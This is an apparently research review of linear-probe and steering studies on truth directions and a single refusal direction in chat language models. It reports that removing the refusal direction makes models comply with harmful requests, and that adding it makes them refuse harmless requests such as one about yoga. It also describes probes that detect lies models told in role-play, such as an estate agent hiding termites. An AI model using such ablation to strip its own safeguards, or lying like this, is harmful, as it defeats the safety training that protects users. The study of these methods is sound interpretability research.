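| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

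The t_A probe gives a wider margin than t_G on affirmative statements, so a researcher who tested it only on those statements would think it excellent.

The model also explains why training on opposites helps. In a set with equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, t_P cancels out of the averages for both true and false statements, so the difference in means is 2t_G.

Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions in the chat version of LLaMA3-8B, using affirmative and negated statements on six topics. The general direction t_G separated true from false statements across both forms with an AUROC of 0.98. On topics left out of the fitting, t_P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as expected from their two-direction model.

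This good fit is also consistent with a separate truth direction for each polarity. Since t_A = t_G + t_P and the negated truth direction is t_G − t_P, both pairs of vectors span the same plane, and no measurement on affirmative and negated statements could favour one pair over the other. Bürger and colleagues needed statements that the model represents as neither affirmative nor negated, and the number comparisons turned out to meet this condition. True and false comparisons separate along t_G but not along t_P. Because t_G still works without polarity, it is a better candidate for a general truth direction than one that works for only a single polarity.

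They also asked how many directions the truth signal occupies. For each dataset, they subtracted the mean activation, which removes most of the variation unrelated to truth, and then averaged the activations for true and false statements separately. Two principal components accounted for more than 60% of the variance in these averages and nearly coincided with t_G and t_P, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" revealed no important third component.

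If the difference between true and false were the same in every dataset, apart from the reversal under negation, the two components would hold all the variance instead of 60%. Up to 40% of the variance therefore comes from differences between datasets or from noise. In the raw activations, the same two components hold only about 10% of the variance, because activations also differ by topic, wording and much else.

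Some of the remainder carries information about truth. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. That probe failed on other topics, so it probably relied on something specific to cities. But when they added statements joined by "and" to its training data, it also worked on joined statements about other topics. The plane therefore leaves out some structure that is not tied to one topic, though they found that this structure added little to classification accuracy.

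### New topics, sentence forms and lies

A direction gives each statement a score, but a classifier also needs a cut-off. Bürger and colleagues found that affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cut-offs. Their classifier, TTPD (training of truth and polarity direction), therefore applies logistic regression to each statement's position along t_G and its position along another direction that separates affirmative from negated statements.

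They compared TTPD with three other methods on topics left out of training and on lies that the model told while playing a role.

| Method | Unseen topics | Role-played lies and honest replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2% | 93.8 ± 1.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7% | 79 ± 8% |
| Difference in means | 92.2 ± 0.4% | 90.5 ± 1.5% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8 ± 6.4% | 73 ± 12% |

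On unseen topics, TTPD did no better than ordinary logistic regression. This is consistent with the training data mattering more than the method, because every method here was trained on both polarities. Differences appeared on test statements less like the training data. TTPD classified "larger than" statements with 98% accuracy and "smaller than" statements with 99%, and its results hardly changed from one training sample to another. Logistic regression averaged 90% and 92%, with standard deviations of 15 and 11 points. TTPD also did better on statements joined by "and" or "or", and it was only a few points less accurate in German than in English.

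The role-played lies are the most ambitious test. Bürger and colleagues took 26 scenarios from earlier work, each in two versions. In one scenario, a buyer asks an estate agent whether a house has pests, and the model writes the agent's reply. In the first version, the house has no pest problem. In the second, it has hidden termites and the agent badly needs a sale. The researchers generated four replies to each of the 52 prompts and applied their classifiers to the activations at the end of each reply. They had trained the classifiers only on simple statements about topics such as cities and chemical symbols.

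The figure of 93.8% covers only 104 of the 208 replies. The first author sorted all of them by hand and judged 55 to be clearly truthful, 49 to be clear lies and 41 to be ambiguous, while 63 fitted no category. This sorting was sometimes subjective, according to the paper. On the 18 ambiguous lies, TTPD's accuracy was only 59%, compared with 68% for logistic regression. Many lies in practice are ambiguous in this way, as when an agent misleads a buyer by admitting only to a "minor issue with termites about a year ago".

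The classifier may also be detecting the pressure to lie rather than the lie, since the model mostly lied in scenarios that gave it a reason to. Bürger and colleagues checked this with six honest replies given under pressure. TTPD labelled 82% of them correctly and difference in means labelled them all correctly, but six replies are too few to rule this out.

Even so, the result is good evidence for a direction that generalises well beyond its training data. The clear lies separated from the clear truths almost perfectly along t_G, with an AUROC of about 1.00, compared with about 0.86 along the direction from logistic regression. Most of TTPD's remaining errors were lies that fell on the wrong side of the cut-off. Similarly, TTPD misclassified about 200 simple statements about cities, all of them false, although t_G separated the true ones from the false ones perfectly. A general direction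 can therefore exist without providing a reliable lie detector, because the right cut-off may differ between kinds of text.

Bürger and colleagues repeated the analysis in chat models from the LLaMA-2, Mistral and Gemma families, with up to 27 billion parameters, and in the base version of LLaMA3-8B, and found a similar plane in each. The base model result shows that the plane does not depend on training to follow instructions.

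### Wider training data and newer models

Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, begin with another case in which probes failed to transfer. A hyperplane is the boundary where a linear probe switches from "false" to "true", and the probe's direction is perpendicular to it. Many researchers had trained linear probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common human misconceptions. Liu and colleagues found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average accuracy close to 50%, or chance, on eight other datasets.

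They concluded that this probe had not found the universal hyperplane, which leaves open whether one exists. They then trained on more than 40 datasets. As with negation, the more ways the training sets differ, the fewer features can correlate with truth in all of them. However, supporters of a general direction can attribute any failed probe to training data that were too narrow. The claim is testable only if someone fixes a broad training set in advance and then tries the probe on something new.

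Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, asked five chat models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." They then searched for directions that would turn "No" into "Yes" for false statements when added, and "Yes" into "No" for true ones when removed. Removing a direction should also leave the model's replies to unrelated instructions almost unchanged. In each model, a single direction switched 98.6% to 100% of the answers.

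Yu and colleagues next searched for cones. A cone is the set of all directions made by adding a few vectors at right angles to each other, in any non-negative amounts. If truth had only one effective direction, cones with more dimensions should fail, since most directions inside them would be far from it. The team tested 64 random directions from each cone. In Qwen2.5-7B, every cone of up to five dimensions switched 100% of the answers, and the five-dimensional cone in Gemma-2-9B switched 97.3%. In the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 100% with two dimensions to 27.1% with five.

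This result supports the general-direction view in that one direction is enough to change nearly all the answers, but it also counts against that view because other directions can do the same in the larger models. Bürger and colleagues' plane does not explain the extra dimensions, because Yu and colleagues used no negated statements.

Under both readings, the experiment counts a direction as successful if adding it pushes the model towards "Yes" and removing it pushes the model towards "No". A direction that meant "answer yes", with no connection to truth, would also pass this test. When Yu and colleagues let the models use any word, some answered "Sí" or "Nein", which suggests that the directions are not tied to particular English words but doesn't distinguish truth from agreement. Asking the model to answer "Yes" to false statements would separate the two. Using negated statements such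 as "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris" would not be enough, because "Yes" would still mean "true".

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Vicidomini, an independent researcher working alone, tested 14 newer and smaller models, each with at most about 3 billion parameters. The method uses pairs of statements that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and takes the direction along which the differences between paired activations are largest.

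The negation result closely matches the two-direction model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the only model in this part of the study, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements. The affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine of −0.415. In Bürger and colleagues' terms, this means that t_P was longer than t_G, which is when their model predicts a reversal.

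When Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs without labelling which was which, the direction of largest difference had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction but only 0.157 with the general one. In a model this small, the general direction is present but is not the most prominent, so a method that selects the most prominent difference will miss it.

Vicidomini also reports that a single axis does badly on mixed material. On statements drawn from TruthfulQA and from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, the axis reached an AUROC of 0.638, while a full linear probe reached 0.841. Vicidomini attributes the gap to the probe's freedom to combine directions, and suggests that truth takes up more dimensions when the material is varied or unfamiliar. But a linear probe also scores each activation along a single direction, its weight vector. The gap therefore shows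 only that the direction of largest difference is a poor choice for this mixture, and the probe's score is some evidence that another single direction can separate true statements from false ones fairly well.

Another part of the study supports a weaker form of universality, in which truth directions have a similar arrangement in different models. Vicidomini fitted a separate truth axis for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer, and measured the cosines between them. The pattern of cosines agreed to some degree in all 91 pairs of models, with an average correlation of 0.80 after a correction for measurement noise. However, this comparison is possible only because the axes for different kinds of fact point in different directions.

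### Limits that supporters acknowledge

Marks and Tegmark studied only the LLaMA-2 family and only simple, uncontroversial statements. They also found that, in the 70-billion-parameter model, difference-in-means probes trained on statements about cities and their negations performed poorly, while those trained on the two kinds of number comparison performed well. Both should have performed well if, as they propose, training on opposites removes misleading features. They leave this as an open question.

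Bürger and colleagues claim less than the title *Truth is Universal* might suggest. They say the truth subspace has at least two dimensions and that other kinds of statement may reveal more, which could differ between models. They tested a limited range of sentence forms and scenarios, and did not test whether altering activations along their two directions changed the models' answers. They also chose a single layer for each model, although Marks and Tegmark's plots show that the directions for statements about cities and for their negations shift from opposite to aligned across the layers of LLaMA-2 13B.

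Yu and colleagues accept that their directions may not apply to claims that depend on context or are partly subjective. They also don't know what the separate dimensions of their cones represent, but suggest that they might correspond to certainty or to particular topics.

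## The case that truth directions depend on the task

Some researchers argue that a language model represents truth along different directions in its activations for different tasks, because the tasks require different processes. The model can judge "The city of Paris is in France" by recalling one fact, but to judge "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" it has to add two numbers, keep the result and subtract a third. On this view, a probe trained on statements about cities finds the direction for recalled facts, which may not separate correct arithmetic from incorrect. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) concludes that models encode several distinct notions of truth, each tied to a skill. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calls the directions for different tasks irreconcilable.

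Both sides expect a probe trained on one narrow task to fail on others, but they disagree about what happens when a probe is trained on many tasks. If a general direction exists, training on many tasks should isolate it, and the probe should work on tasks it wasn't trained on. If each task has its own direction, training on many tasks can only add those directions together, and the probe should still fail on a new task unless that task resembles one it was trained on.

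### Input truth and answer correctness

Much of the evidence comes from studies of answer correctness. Orgad and colleagues and Azizian and colleagues ask a model a question, let it write an answer, and look in its activations for a sign that the answer is right. Marks and Tegmark instead study input truth, by giving the model a finished statement and looking for a sign that the statement is true.

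The statement "37 + 15 = 52" is true whichever model reads it, but one model may answer "What is 37 + 15?" correctly and another may not. Whether an answer is correct therefore depends partly on how hard the question is for that model, so a probe for correctness can score well just by detecting difficulty.

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2025) examined activations taken after a model had read a question but before it had written anything. In three model families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, a direction fitted to trivia questions predicted whether the model would answer correctly, including on other knowledge datasets. Because no answer existed yet, the direction cannot have encoded whether a particular answer was true. Scores along this direction also correlated strongly with whether a model replied "I don't know", which suggests that the direction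 measures something like confidence.

Question difficulty explains only part of what these probes detect. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question from the chat version of Mistral 7B and picked the one their probe scored highest. Because all 30 answer the same question, its difficulty can't help the probe choose between them. Accuracy still rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, mostly ones where the model usually answered wrongly or gave many different answers. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) also finds two sources of the signal, one that depends on information flowing from the question to the answer and one that comes from the answer alone.

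Probes for answer correctness thus probably pick up a mixture of signals. If the mixture changes from task to task, a probe can fail to transfer even though one of those signals is a general truth signal. Such failures are therefore weaker evidence for task-dependent truth directions than they first appear.

### Probes for the model's own answers

Orgad and colleagues studied Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a base and a chat version, on ten datasets. The tasks included trivia, film casts, arithmetic, the sentiment of film reviews and working out what a pronoun refers to. They found that a probe's performance depends heavily on which token it reads. In the answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best place to probe is "Hartford", not the end of the sentence. In the chat version of Mistral 7B, moving the probe to the exact answer raised its AUROC from 0.71 to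 0.85 on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and from 0.74 to 0.92 on arithmetic. Weak probes therefore don't explain the later failures to transfer between tasks.

The researchers then tested probes trained on each dataset on all the others. They reported the AUROC or one minus the AUROC, whichever was larger, so that a perfectly reversed probe would count as a success. Scores on this measure can't fall below 0.5, so it means little that most were above it. A more informative result is that transferred probes rarely beat a baseline that needs no probe. This baseline measures confidence by the lowest raw score, before conversion to probabilities, that the model gave to any token of its answer.

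The exceptions followed a pattern, with probes transferring among tasks that require recalling facts, such as trivia and film casts, and among tasks that require common sense, such as resolving pronouns. This is the main reason that Orgad and colleagues call truthfulness "skill-specific". They could not explain the asymmetric transfer they also found from trivia to arithmetic. The baseline is also demanding, because a general truth signal, if a model had one, would probably affect the model's confidence too. A probe that only matches the baseline could therefore still be detecting such a signal.

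Azizian and colleagues looked at the directions themselves. They used the chat versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, together with Phi-4 Mini, and seven datasets:

- general knowledge: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA
- reading comprehension: SQuAD
- biology: BioASQ
- arithmetic and mathematical word problems: SVAMP and GSM8K

Each model wrote its answers, and another language model judged them. The researchers trained logistic regression probes on the activations at the end of each answer and tested every probe on every dataset. The general-knowledge probes worked on one another's datasets, while the biology and mathematics probes mostly worked only on their own.

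In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues call near-orthogonal. That description is loose, since a cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees and is far higher than chance would produce. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, had a cosine above 0.7. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59, so cosine accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer. Azizian and colleagues attribute the transfer failures to the angles, but Ying and colleagues attribute the modest correlation to the use of plain cosine similarity as the measure.

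Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which give most entries of the activation a weight of zero. For most pairs of tasks, the entries with non-zero weights overlapped by less than 15%. This is weaker evidence of task dependence than it might seem, because when several entries carry similar information, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the rest. Two probes can therefore select different entries but use much the same information.

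Their best evidence comes from training on several tasks at once, because this tests the point on which the two sides disagree. Whichever of the seven datasets the researchers left out, a probe trained on the other six did substantially worse on it than a probe trained on that dataset. The best weighted sum of the six separate probes also did worse than a probe trained on the left-out task, even though the researchers used that task's own labels to find the weights. The best direction for the new task therefore lay at least partly outside the space that the other six span. A more elaborate classifier, which routed each activation to some of 16 small neural networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets, even when the researchers chose its settings by looking at the left-out task.

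However, a single probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well on each as a probe trained on that dataset alone. This could support a general direction, and Ying and colleagues use a similar result of their own to argue for one. Azizian and colleagues argue instead that the single probe could combine a separate direction for each task. If seven vectors of equal length are at right angles to each other, their sum has a cosine of 1/√7, or about 0.38, with each of them, so it could work on every task without representing anything the tasks share. The team found that adding up the seven probes worked about as well as training on all the data, and argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with each other. But adding also works if all seven vectors point the same way, so this result fits both views. The failure on held-out tasks is harder to explain if there is a general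 direction, although six datasets is few compared with the more than 40 that Liu and colleagues used.

Later studies have found similar failures but have not settled how much training on more datasets helps. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a set of correct and hallucinated answers, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A linear probe fitted to HaluEval scored 0.99, so right and wrong answers could be separated linearly, but not along the direction learned from TruthfulQA. Training on more than one dataset raised transfer to science and common-sense questions by 23 to 42 points in three chat models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, a much better result than Azizian and colleagues got with their mixtures.

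*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions for science questions, secondary-school biology and TruthfulQA in five models. No pair had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most were below 0.17. Yet using the science-question direction to choose answers on TruthfulQA raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points in a Qwen model, 8.6 in a Llama model and 12.9 in a Gemma model. So directions that look almost unrelated can still transfer to some extent.

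Probes also sometimes fail to transfer between datasets that require much the same skills. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained hallucination detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on HaluEval. They scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summarisation, although RAGTruth also contains summaries. In medicine, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* found that a change of register left the direction largely intact, but transfer broke down between two collections of exam questions, which presumably require much the same skills. Some of the apparent dependence on the task may therefore be dependence on the dataset's style and typical errors.

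Whatever their cause, these failures matter to anyone who wants to use such a probe as a safeguard. Azizian and colleagues tried to keep the share of wrong answers that a probe accepts on an unfamiliar task below 30%. With an ordinary cut-off, the probe accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and 52% of right ones. The most cautious method they tried reduced these figures to 9% and 24%.

### From simple statements to logic and questions

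Studies of input truth avoid the complications of a model's own answers, and they give more support for a general direction. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on statements about six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and Spanish words. To check that the pattern did not come from the probes themselves, they replaced Llama 3.1 8B's trained weights with random ones. On one topic, probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random weights and 1.0 with the trained ones.

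Bao and colleagues first tested negation by training probes on affirmative statements and testing them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. Success here only means an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level. Still, the four kinds of probe gave similar results in the stronger models, and Bao and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures came from the models and not from the probes. They suggest that weaker models have no consistent truth direction.

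Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama 3.1 8B, though less well with "or" on three topics. They then tried the same probes on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and on the model's own answers to TriviaQA. This last test concerns the correctness of the model's answers rather than the truth of statements in its input. Bao and colleagues consider the transfer to question answering good, but Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, describe it as weaker than the transfer across logical forms.

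Both descriptions have some support. On TriviaQA, 55.29% of the model's sampled answers were correct. The probe labelled 80.26% of the answers true, and 64.06% of those were correct. The probe therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones, so it was a poor filter at that cut-off. On MMLU, however, probes trained on simple statements generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. If each task had its own direction, training on MMLU should have given the better probe. The MMLU-trained probes may have done worse because MMLU spreads a few thousand questions over many subjects, which makes it hard to learn from.

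### From one fact to counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues suspected that transfer depends on how much work a model must do to check a statement. Benchmarks such as MMLU differ from simple statements in many ways, including subject and ambiguity, so the researchers wrote nine tasks that require increasing numbers of steps.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
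| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Two facts | It is the case both that … and … |
| Comparing two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| Counting twice over six cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece: … |
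| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

The city tasks all draw on the same knowledge, so a model that can locate single cities already has the facts it needs for the harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues fitted a logistic regression probe at every layer of four chat models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B). The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

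**Layers.** From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on single facts classified new single facts almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probe scored false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC close to 0. By the middle layers, it classified both forms well. A researcher who chose a layer using only the single-fact score could therefore pick one where the probe fails on negation.

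Bürger and colleagues' two-direction model accounts for this. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance, compared with about 0.1 for the general direction. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one, whose share was falling. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane with two equally important directions is a stage in the model's processing and not a fixed property of how it represents truth. This limits the claim in *Truth is Universal*, but it is little evidence against a general direction for simple facts, since the general direction grows stronger with depth.

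Truth probes for facts and two-city comparisons were nearly perfect in the early to middle layers, whereas those for counting and arithmetic did best in much later layers. Transfer between tasks also broke down as the tasks became harder. At layer 25, a probe trained on comparing two cities scored 0.57 on counting over five cities, barely above chance, while a probe trained on that counting task scored 0.82.

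Poulis and colleagues argue that the score of 0.82 rules out the explanation that the model can't do the task. The score shows that the activations contain some usable information that the transferred probe misses, but it is well below perfect separation. A probe could reach such a score from a rough estimate of how many cities match, even if the model hasn't counted them. In the two-city task, the model can also avoid counting by checking each city separately, as it does for two facts joined by "and". The activations used to train a probe on this task may therefore never have contained the result of a count.

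Tests with longer lists of cities support this. The AUROC of a probe trained and tested on the same task fell from about 1.0 with two cities to about 0.8 with three, then changed little with four or five. The difficulty therefore seems to begin when the shortcut stops working.

Performance declined similarly on arithmetic. Probes trained on one operation did much worse on two and worse again on three, and probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. Yet the one-operation probe had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks at layer 25. This is difficult to explain if arithmetic and recalled facts have wholly separate truth directions. In this model, the number of steps seems to affect transfer more than whether a statement involves arithmetic or recalled facts.

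**Instructions.** Most studies of input truth show the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements with the question "Is the following correct?" before them and "Answer:" after them. For the simple factual tasks, this gave directions almost at right angles to those from bare statements. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. The instruction also improved transfer from arithmetic to the three simplest factual tasks. The score rose from 0.96 to 1.0 for probes trained on one operation, and from a weak result to 0.96 for probes trained on two. In the Gemma models, the clearer improvement was in transfer from the counting tasks to the simple facts.

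In control prompts, keeping the question but leaving out "Answer:" gave directions close to those from bare statements. Keeping "Answer:" but replacing the question with a meaningless sentence such as "Green table running bright." moved the directions somewhat, but did not improve transfer as much as the full prompt did. The full effect seems to require both parts. This may be because the full prompt leaves the model about to write its verdict, and the probe detects that word. Very different tasks could then look alike because they share a verdict, even if the model computed it differently in each.

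### Replies to the task-dependent view

The models in these studies may be too small to show a truth direction that generalises across tasks. Poulis and colleagues used models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and neither Orgad and colleagues nor Azizian and colleagues went above 8 billion. Bao and colleagues found that consistency under negation improved with more capable models, and Marks and Tegmark found that the directions for two kinds of number comparison converged only in their 70-billion-parameter model. But larger models may not generalise across every task either. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues included models of up to 70 billion parameters, and their direction for predicting correct answers still transferred poorly to questions that need mathematical reasoning. Whether size would help with input truth remains open, because none of these studies tested counting or multi-step arithmetic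 in a model that large. Poulis and colleagues also note that they did not test reasoning models.

Another reply is that probes may fail on the harder statements because longer statements have different activations, regardless of difficulty. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that the harder statements in their tasks are also longer. Length may explain part of the decline over the whole set of tasks, but it is a less convincing explanation for counting, where adding a single city name to a list of two caused most of the drop and adding more made little further difference.

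The most serious objection is that a model can't represent the truth of a statement it has not worked out. When a model reads "(37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13", it has a fixed number of layers in which to do the calculation before the probe is applied. The false equations in Poulis and colleagues' data differ from the correct result by at most 10, so a rough estimate will often not be enough to detect them. With one version of the prompt, even a probe trained on three-operation equations scored only 0.59 on new ones. When a probe trained on another task also fails on these equations, the most likely explanation is that the model's activations contain little information about whether they are true. A fairer test would first prompt the model to judge each statement, then measure transfer only where its judgements are reliable. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' outputs, so their results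 cannot show whether the models failed to work out if the equations were true or represented their truth along a different direction.

This objection does not explain all of the failures. On HaluEval, a newly fitted probe was almost perfect, while the transferred one was reversed. Orgad and colleagues' probes for arithmetic answers scored 0.92 or more on their own task in all four models. In those cases the activations contained information about correctness, but a probe trained on another task could not detect it reliably.

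## The case for one refusal direction

Supporters claim that each chat model has one direction that controls whether it refuses a harmful request, whatever the kind of harm. A broader version of the claim adds that this direction works across languages. The evidence comes mainly from interventions, whereas most of the dispute about truth concerns probes.

### The experiment on 13 chat models

The main evidence comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 open-weight chat models released in 2023 and 2024.

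| Family | Parameters (billions) | Safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Chat | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | Fine-tuning |
| Yi Chat | 6, 34 | Fine-tuning |
| Gemma | 2, 7 | Preference optimisation |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7, 13, 70 | Preference optimisation |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 8, 70 | Preference optimisation |

The mix of training methods is useful, because a direction found after only one of them might be a by-product of that method.

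For each model, the researchers computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones, at every layer and at each template marker after the request. The harmful requests included one for phishing ideas, and the harmless ones included one for two benefits of going to college.

The researchers tested each of the resulting vectors on a small validation set, looking for one that reduced refusal of harmful requests when removed, caused refusal of harmless ones when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour little. They left out the last layers because a vector there might only make a word such as "I" (as in "I cannot") more likely.

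The researchers chose the vector for its effect on refusal, so it needs to be tested on requests that played no part in the choice. The test on harmful requests is fairly demanding, because the researchers used three collections to compute the candidate vectors, a fourth to choose among them and a fifth, JailbreakBench, for the final test. JailbreakBench has 100 requests in ten categories, including malware, fraud, harassment, privacy and disinformation. The harmless requests all came from Alpaca, a single collection of everyday instructions, so they are a weaker test of generalisation.

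With the direction removed, the models largely stopped refusing the harmful test requests. The researchers report only the combined result for all ten categories, which could hide a weaker effect in one of them. But if most categories had their own unrelated directions, the models would have kept refusing most of the requests.

### Making a model refuse harmless requests

In the opposite experiment, Arditi and colleagues added the full difference-in-means vector, at the layer it came from, while the models processed 100 new harmless requests and wrote their replies. The models normally answered such requests, but they refused them with the vector added.

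When asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, Gemma 7B normally gave a list that began with flexibility and strength. With the vector added, it refused and warned that yoga can be dangerous and that some poses strain the body. It also refused to explain a machine learning algorithm in one sentence, on the grounds that people can use such algorithms for malicious purposes. When asked to list some present continuous verbs, it refused and called this "illegal and unethical".

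The replies in these examples are fluent and mostly fit the request. The yoga reply, for instance, uses a real fact about yoga to justify refusing. The model still seems to process the request normally and differs mainly in how it responds. A vector that only disrupted the model would be more likely to produce garbled or irrelevant text.

The size of the effect varied between models. To measure it quickly, the researchers added up the probabilities of the words with which a model usually begins a refusal. Calling this total P, they computed the log-odds:

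score = ln(P / (1 − P))

A score of 0 means that a refusal is as likely as not, and a positive score means that it is more likely. After the researchers added the vector, the average score on the harmless validation requests was 7.68 in Llama 3 8B, 6.85 in Gemma 7B, 1.11 in Qwen 7B and 0.13 in Llama 3 70B. For a single request, a score of 6.85 corresponds to a refusal probability of about 99.9%, and 0.13 to about 53%. The researchers selected a vector only if its score on these validation requests was positive.

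### What "mediated by a single direction" means

When Arditi and colleagues say that a direction mediates refusal, they mean that it is a link in a causal chain. A harmful request moves the activations along the direction, and this movement causes the refusal. They describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient:

- Necessary: without it, the model no longer refuses requests that it would normally refuse.
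- Sufficient: adding it makes the model refuse requests that it would normally answer.

The direction is sufficient for refusal only when the rest of the model is working, because later layers still have to turn the changed activations into a written refusal. The claim that it is necessary covers only the kinds of refusal tested. "Single" means that one direction is enough to control refusal, though other directions may also control it. The researchers chose the best candidate in each model without looking for others, and they describe their paper as an existence proof. Later studies looked for others and found cones of directions that affect refusal.

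The claim is also about one direction per model. Each model has its own activation space, so the refusal vector from Gemma 7B is different from the one from Llama 3 8B.

Even with these limits, the two interventions show more than a probe could, since Noël found that vocabulary alone is almost enough to separate these harmful and harmless requests. Removing the direction might prevent refusals by damaging the model's ability to recognise harmful requests, but that would not explain why adding the same vector causes refusals. Adding the vector might disturb the model so much that it falls back on a stock refusal, but that would not explain why removing the direction prevents refusals. Both results make sense if later layers use the activation's position along this direction to determine whether the reply will be a refusal.

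### Transfer across languages

Refusals begin with different words in different languages, so a direction that only promoted English phrases such as "I cannot" should not work in Korean or Thai. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang and colleagues tested this by machine-translating the English requests into 13 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. They tested chat models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi families on 572 harmful requests in each language. They then translated the replies back into English, and a separate model judged whether each was a refusal.

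The English direction affected refusal in all the other languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai requests in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B also affected refusal across languages. In the same three models, adding the English, German or Thai direction reduced compliance with harmful requests to near zero in most languages.

Yoruba was the exception. Gemma 2 9B initially complied with 58% of the harmful requests in Yoruba, and adding the English vector reduced this only to 28%. The researchers therefore limit their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which a model already refuses reliably. This makes the claim weaker than the word "universal" suggests, but it is still substantive, because a model could refuse reliably in both English and Thai while using a different direction for each.

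Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the directions being approximately parallel. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the cosine similarities between the languages' directions were consistently high and peaked around layer 12. The paper shows them only as colours on a heatmap, so they are hard to compare with the cosines reported for truth directions. Some of the similarity may come from shared subject matter, because the requests in each language are translations of the same originals, but this does not easily explain why the vectors also affect refusal.

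Models often refuse less reliably outside English, which is puzzling if the refusal direction is the same across languages. The researchers suggest that the refusal signal is weaker in other languages because harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are compact and far apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English and between 0.21 and 0.25 for German, Thai and Chinese. But it was 0.32 for Yoruba, even though the model refused far less often in Yoruba than in German. Separation, at least by this measure, therefore does not fully explain the differences in refusal.

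*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found similar transfer in a masked diffusion model, which generates text by filling in hidden tokens instead of always writing from left to right. Refusal vectors from English and Chinese each affected refusal in the other language.

### Languages with little training data

The original study included only one clearly low-resource language, Yoruba. Low-resource languages have little text and few tools for building language models. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiments in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik with Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests before and after Ivanova added the English direction.

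| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

Ivanova calls the effect in Bashkir and Tajik partial and concludes that universality is a matter of degree. Even so, the English direction removed more than half of the compliant replies in both languages, where the model had rarely refused before.

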